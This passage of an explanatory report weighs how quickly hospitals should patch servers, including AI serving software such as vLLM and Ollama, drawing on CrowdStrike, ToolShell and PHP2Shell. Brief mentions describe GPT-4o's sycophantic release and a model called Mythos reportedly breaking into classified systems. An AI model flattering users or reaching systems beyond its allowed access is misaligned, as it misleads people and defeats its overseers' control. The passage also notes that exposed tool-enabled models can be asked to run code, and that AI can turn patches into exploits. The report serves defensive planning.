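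Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, measured the outage's effect on American hospitals. Their team was already scanning hospitals' internet-facing systems to detect ransomware attacks, so it could compare 19 July with the two weeks before. Of 2,232 hospitals with data, 759 (34%) had disruptions. Of the 1,098 failed services the researchers looked up, 239 dealt directly with patient care, such as fetal monitoring and access to medical scans. Most hospitals whose recovery the team could time were back within six hours, but 8% took more than two days.

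The scans covered only hospitals that use Epic's record software and detected only systems reachable from the internet, so they would have missed crashed bedside computers at a hospital whose website stayed up. They also cannot show whether any patient was harmed. The timing makes CrowdStrike the likely cause, because failed connections to hospital record systems rose from an average of six a day to 128 on 19 July.

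### ToolShell and the hosted service that escaped

SharePoint is Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation. Customers can run it on their own servers or use SharePoint Online, which Microsoft hosts. In July 2025 attackers combined several flaws to break into the on-premise version, in an attack known as ToolShell that did not affect SharePoint Online. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) dates the first attempts to 7 July. It attributes the early attacks to two Chinese state groups and a third group, probably also based in China, which began installing ransomware on 18 July.

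Microsoft's regular update of 8 July only partly closed the flaws, and attackers found a way around it. According to Microsoft's *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025), full fixes followed on 20 and 21 July. A ministry that installed the first update the day it appeared was therefore still open to attack for 12 days, and had no obvious reason to worry until Microsoft's warning on 19 July.

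Attackers also stole machine keys, the secret values a SharePoint server uses to recognise its own data. Someone with those keys can get back in after the server has been patched, so Microsoft told customers to install the fix and replace the keys. In its alert *Microsoft Releases Guidance on Exploitation of SharePoint Vulnerabilities* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA told owners who could not turn on a particular malware scanner to disconnect public-facing servers until a fix was ready.

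The number of victims is uncertain. CyberScoop's *Microsoft SharePoint attacks ensnare 400 victims, including federal agencies* reported more than 400 affected organisations, citing the security company Eye Security. But Eye Security's *SharePoint Attacks* (2025), published later that month, reported 396 compromised systems in 145 organisations, with government accounting for 30% of the infections. CIO Dive reported that an information-sharing body for US states had warned more than 150 state and local agencies that attackers were targeting them. According to Cybersecurity Dive, scans on the Wednesday after the full fixes came out confirmed that 424 servers were still vulnerable, which was probably an undercount because it excluded servers the scanners could not test.

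The US Energy Department was among the victims, along with the agency that oversees Los Alamos. A department spokesperson told CyberScoop that the damage was minimal partly because the department mostly used Microsoft's cloud. The explanation is convenient for the department, but it fits the facts, since these flaws did not affect SharePoint Online and staff who used it had no patch to install.

Hosted services can also be breached. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read hosted email at the US State and Commerce departments, which could not have prevented the breach by patching. ToolShell is good evidence that a vendor can spare its customers urgent patching, but much weaker evidence that hosted services suffer fewer break-ins overall.

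### Flaws in vLLM and Ollama

Serving software is younger than Windows or SharePoint and changes faster. It also sits next to the most sensitive data a hospital has, because every prompt passes through it. These are some of the serious flaws that researchers found in 2025 and 2026:

| Software | What an attacker could do | When the fix came |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, with an add-on for spreading work across servers | Run code on the server by sending data to an open network port | April 2025, about four months after the flawed version |
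| vLLM, when serving models that accept video | Run code on the server by sending a link to a doctored video | Early 2026, more than nine months after the flawed version |
| Ollama's model loader | Read the server's memory, including other users' conversations | 25 February 2026 |
| Ollama's automatic updater for Windows | Run code on the computer through the updater | Still unfixed on 10 May 2026 |

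The vLLM add-on used pickle, a common way of packing data in Python. Pickled data can contain instructions that the receiving program runs while unpacking it, so a program should never unpack pickled data from untrusted sources. In November 2025 the security company Oligo reported the same mistake in serving software from Meta, Nvidia and several other developers, who had copied code from one another. A hospital that switched from vLLM to a rival because of this flaw could have found the same flaw there.

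Ollama's loader read past the end of its data, roughly the same flaw as Falcon's. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) describes how an attacker without a password could use this flaw to copy system prompts, passwords for other services and users' conversations in three requests. An outsider could not have sent those requests to an isolation-first server like the one in Bonn, but anyone already on the hospital's network might have been able to.

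The fix for this flaw was available for 69 days before the security company Cyera described the problem publicly on 5 May. A hospital that updated Ollama every month would already have been protected, while one that updated only when it heard of a security problem would have started after attackers could read the same announcement. The Windows flaws are harder to handle because they are in the updater itself. NewMaxx, a blogger whose post is the main source here, advised users to turn off automatic updates, but they must then install every later fix themselves.

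Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, and it has no login of its own. If someone changes a setting so that colleagues can use the model, and no firewall stands in the way, the whole internet can use it too. Several groups have scanned for such servers:

- Cisco Talos, the networking company's security research team, found 1,139 in September 2025.
- SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, a joint survey with the scanning company Censys, recorded 175,108 different hosts in 130 countries.
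- A researcher found about 25,000 in April 2026, of which 3,550 were in Germany, according to AI Productivity's *25,000 Ollama Servers Left Open to the Internet, 30% in the EU*.
- Cyera put the figure at about 300,000 in May 2026.

Most of the rise from 1,139 to 25,000, which AI Productivity presents as 22-fold growth in seven months, probably comes from different ways of counting. SentinelOne scanned for 293 days and counted every host it saw even once, so a home computer whose internet address changed each week could appear dozens of times. SecurityWeek's *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse* reports that about 23,000 of the hosts accounted for most of the activity. That is close to the April figure of 25,000, which is therefore a reasonable estimate of how many servers stay open to strangers for long periods.

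About half of the hosts SentinelOne found could also call tools, meaning the model could run code or contact other systems. A stranger who reaches such a server may be able to make the model do this by asking, without exploiting a software flaw.

None of these surveys counted the servers still running a vulnerable version, and there seems to be no such count for vLLM either. The surveys also don't identify the servers' owners, most of whom are probably hobbyists and small companies. A scan would not find a hospital's server behind a firewall. The surveys are evidence of how easily people expose a model by accident, and a hospital can check for such exposure by scanning its own addresses from outside its network.

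### How long to wait before installing a patch

The NHS trusts waited too long, while CrowdStrike's customers would have been better off waiting a few hours. A simple formula describes the trade-off. If an institution waits d days before installing an update, its expected cost is

h·d·E + q·B·exp(−d/τ)

The first part is the risk of staying unpatched, where h is the chance of a successful attack on a given day and E is the damage it would do. The second is the risk of a bad update, where q is the chance that the update is faulty and B is the damage from installing a faulty one. This second risk shrinks as the days pass, because other customers install the update first and find the fault. The time they typically need is τ.

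Suppose a hospital puts E at £200,000 and B at £100,000. This value of E is close to the lost activity per infected trust in the WannaCry week (£5.9 million divided by 34 is about £174,000). The hospital also assumes that one update in 50 is faulty (q = 0.02) and that others take about two days to notice a fault (τ = 2). The table gives the expected cost for three values of h.

| Wait | h = 0.001 | h = 0.003 | h = 0.01 |
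|---|---|---|---|
| None | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| 1 day | £1,410 | £1,810 | £3,210 |
| 3.2 days | £1,040 | £2,320 | £6,800 |
| 30 days | £6,000 | £18,000 | £60,000 |

The total risk is lowest when one more day of waiting adds as much risk as it removes, at d = τ·ln(qB/(τhE)). When h is 0.001, that is 2 × ln 5, or about 3.2 days. When h is 0.01, the logarithm is negative, so the hospital should install the update at once. With these figures, waiting reduces the total risk only if h is below 0.005, or one chance in 200 a day.

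The ToolShell attacks give a rough idea of the real rate of compromise. Eye Security scanned about 27,000 SharePoint servers over about five days and found 396 compromised systems, or close to 0.003 per server per day. At that rate, the best wait before patching is about one day. The rate for unpatched servers was higher, because the 27,000 included servers that were already protected.

The best wait before installing an update also depends on how long others take to find a fault. CrowdStrike needed 78 minutes to withdraw its rules. If every bad update were found that quickly, the best wait at the lowest attack rate would be about seven hours. But if others need more than ten days to find a fault, the best wait drops to zero, because the hospital would risk attack while learning almost nothing. A fault that makes summaries omit allergies could easily take that long to find, so the hospital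 has to look for it with its own test set.

New weights need a separate calculation, since installing them seldom closes a security hole. Suppose the daily chance of serious harm from keeping the old model is only 0.0001, one new model in ten has a fault that matters, and others take two weeks to find it. With the same E and B, the best wait is about 50 days. The hospital could therefore patch vLLM within a day or so but wait seven weeks before installing a new version of the model. It should rerun its test set after the vLLM patch too.

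The formula leaves out a good deal:

- The chance of attack is not the same every day. For eight weeks after the March 2017 alert, WannaCry infected no trust, and then it infected 14% of them in one day.
- An update may not work. ToolShell's first patch left customers exposed, and an intruder who got in earlier may still be there after the second.
- E and B vary widely. Barts Health, a London trust, put its own WannaCry losses at about £4.8 million, and at that figure the hospital should install the patch immediately even at the lowest attack rate in the table.
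- If every hospital waits for the others to find the faults, nobody finds them.
- Staff have to do the work, and a hospital that stops its AI server for an update loses its use for a while.

The formula also leaves out steps that a hospital can take straight away to lower h while it waits. It can require a login for the model, or set the firewall so that only the record system can reach it. These changes take perhaps an hour and cannot change the model's answers. With them in place, a few days of testing adds much less risk.

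### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs a large share of websites, including those built with WordPress. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that security researchers found them in audits that used OpenAI and Google models.

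The researchers and developers had planned to announce the PHP flaws and the fixes together, but details leaked first (Alspach, *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation*, 2026). Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the patches came out (InfoQ, *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack*, 2026), and security companies also saw attempts before the release (Arghire, *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*, 2026). Hospitals could not have patched in time to stop those attempts. They could only have restricted access to their servers, as the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation did for a while (TechTarget, *PHP2Shell postmortem*, 2026).

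InfoQ reports that on the day of the release, many operators struggled to work out whether they ran PHP, where to get the right package and how to tell that the fix was in place. A hospital could have the same difficulty with Ollama or vLLM, which may be running inside a product it bought for something else. The hospital needs a list of every program on its servers, with version numbers, before the next announcement.

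On 26 October, after the first PHP2Shell patch, Fadilpašić (2026) reported a related flaw that would not get an emergency fix (*Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug*). In November, PHP's developers patched seven more critical flaws, one of which came from an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

The damage seems to have been smaller than many feared. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported no mass attacks. It is not known whether the early attackers used AI.

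AI still changes the timing in two ways. Researchers and criminals can both use it to search old code for flaws, which leads to more patches each year and more decisions about how long to wait before installing them. After a patch to open-source software comes out, attackers can also use AI to compare the old and new versions, see what the developers changed, and write an attack on machines that still run the old one. In CAISI's tests, the open-weight GLM-5.2 was about half as good at this as the best American models, but an attacker can run it without a vendor monitoring its use.

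If this raises h from 0.001 to 0.01 in the days after a patch, the hospital in the example should install the patch immediately instead of waiting three days. A hospital that updates its servers on a fixed date each quarter waits 45 days on average. This delay costs it £9,000 per critical update at the lower rate and £90,000 at the higher one. The formula overstates the second figure because it adds up the daily chances as if a hospital could suffer several separate attacks.

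### Staged rollout

An institution or vendor can limit the harm from a faulty update by installing it on a few machines first. CrowdStrike adopted this method for its detection rules after the crash. It works in stages:

1. The vendor tests the update on its own machines.
2. It sends the update to a small group of customers' machines, called a canary after the birds that miners carried to detect gas.
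3. It waits for a set time, which engineers call baking, and watches for crashes, false alarms and slow performance.
4. If nothing goes wrong, it sends the update to a larger group, or ring, and waits again.
5. If something goes wrong at any stage, it stops and restores the old version on the machines that have the new one.

If CrowdStrike had first sent its July 2024 rules to 1% of the machines and waited an hour, it would have crashed about 85,000 of them instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike now lets customers choose where and when they receive detection rules, so a hospital can update its office computers before those in its operating theatres.

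Staging can also reduce the total expected cost in the formula. If a hospital with ten servers first patches only one, the expected cost of a faulty update falls from £2,000 to £200. If any fault appears within a day and the hospital then updates the rest, the day's exposure adds £200 when h is 0.001. The total is £400, compared with £1,040 for the best wait without staging. When h is 0.01, a day's exposure costs £2,000, so staging is slightly worse than updating every server at once. A six-hour trial would reduce the total to £700, if any fault appeared within that time.

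A hospital with a single AI server has no second machine to try the update on. It could send one ward's requests to the new version and the rest to the old, but only if the server has enough memory for two copies of the model. On the Bonn server, even one copy of R1 fit only after compression. A cheaper option is to rent or keep a small test machine that runs the same serving software with a smaller model. That would catch crashes and broken connections, but it could not show how the large model's answers had changed.

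Staged rollouts work best for catching obvious faults. OpenAI first gave its sycophantic version of GPT-4o to a small group of users, who liked it, so their feedback did not reveal the fault.

### What an air gap does to the calculation

Cutting a server off from outside networks lowers h because remote attackers can't reach it. It also raises d, because staff have to learn of the patch, carry it in by hand and test it, and on a classified network they may also need approval. These steps could plausibly take two months in total.

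For the hospital with an h of 0.001, the best wait cost £1,040. If it disconnected the server and took 60 days to install each patch, faulty updates would hardly matter, because others would have found them long before. Disconnecting would cost less than the best wait if the air gap cut the daily chance of attack at least twelvefold. If attackers using AI had raised that chance to 0.01 for connected servers, the cheapest option for a connected server would be immediate patching at £2,000, and the air gap would have to cut the chance 60-fold.

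A real air gap can probably achieve that against strangers on the internet. It does much less against an employee, an infected drive or a doctored model file. Many supposedly closed networks are also larger and better connected than their owners think, as N3 was in 2017. If an intruder gets in, an old, unpatched flaw makes the rest of the network easier to take over, which raises E. Senator Warner's account of Mythos breaking into classified systems suggests this can be a serious weakness.

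An air gap fully protects a server against faulty updates pushed over the internet. CrowdStrike's rules reached only machines that were online during the 78 minutes, so a disconnected server would have missed them. It would also miss an urgent fix, so an institution that isolates its AI server should arrange a fast way to bring one in beforehand. The institution could carry in routine updates once a month and name two people who may bring in an emergency patch within a day, once the patch has passed a short list of tests.
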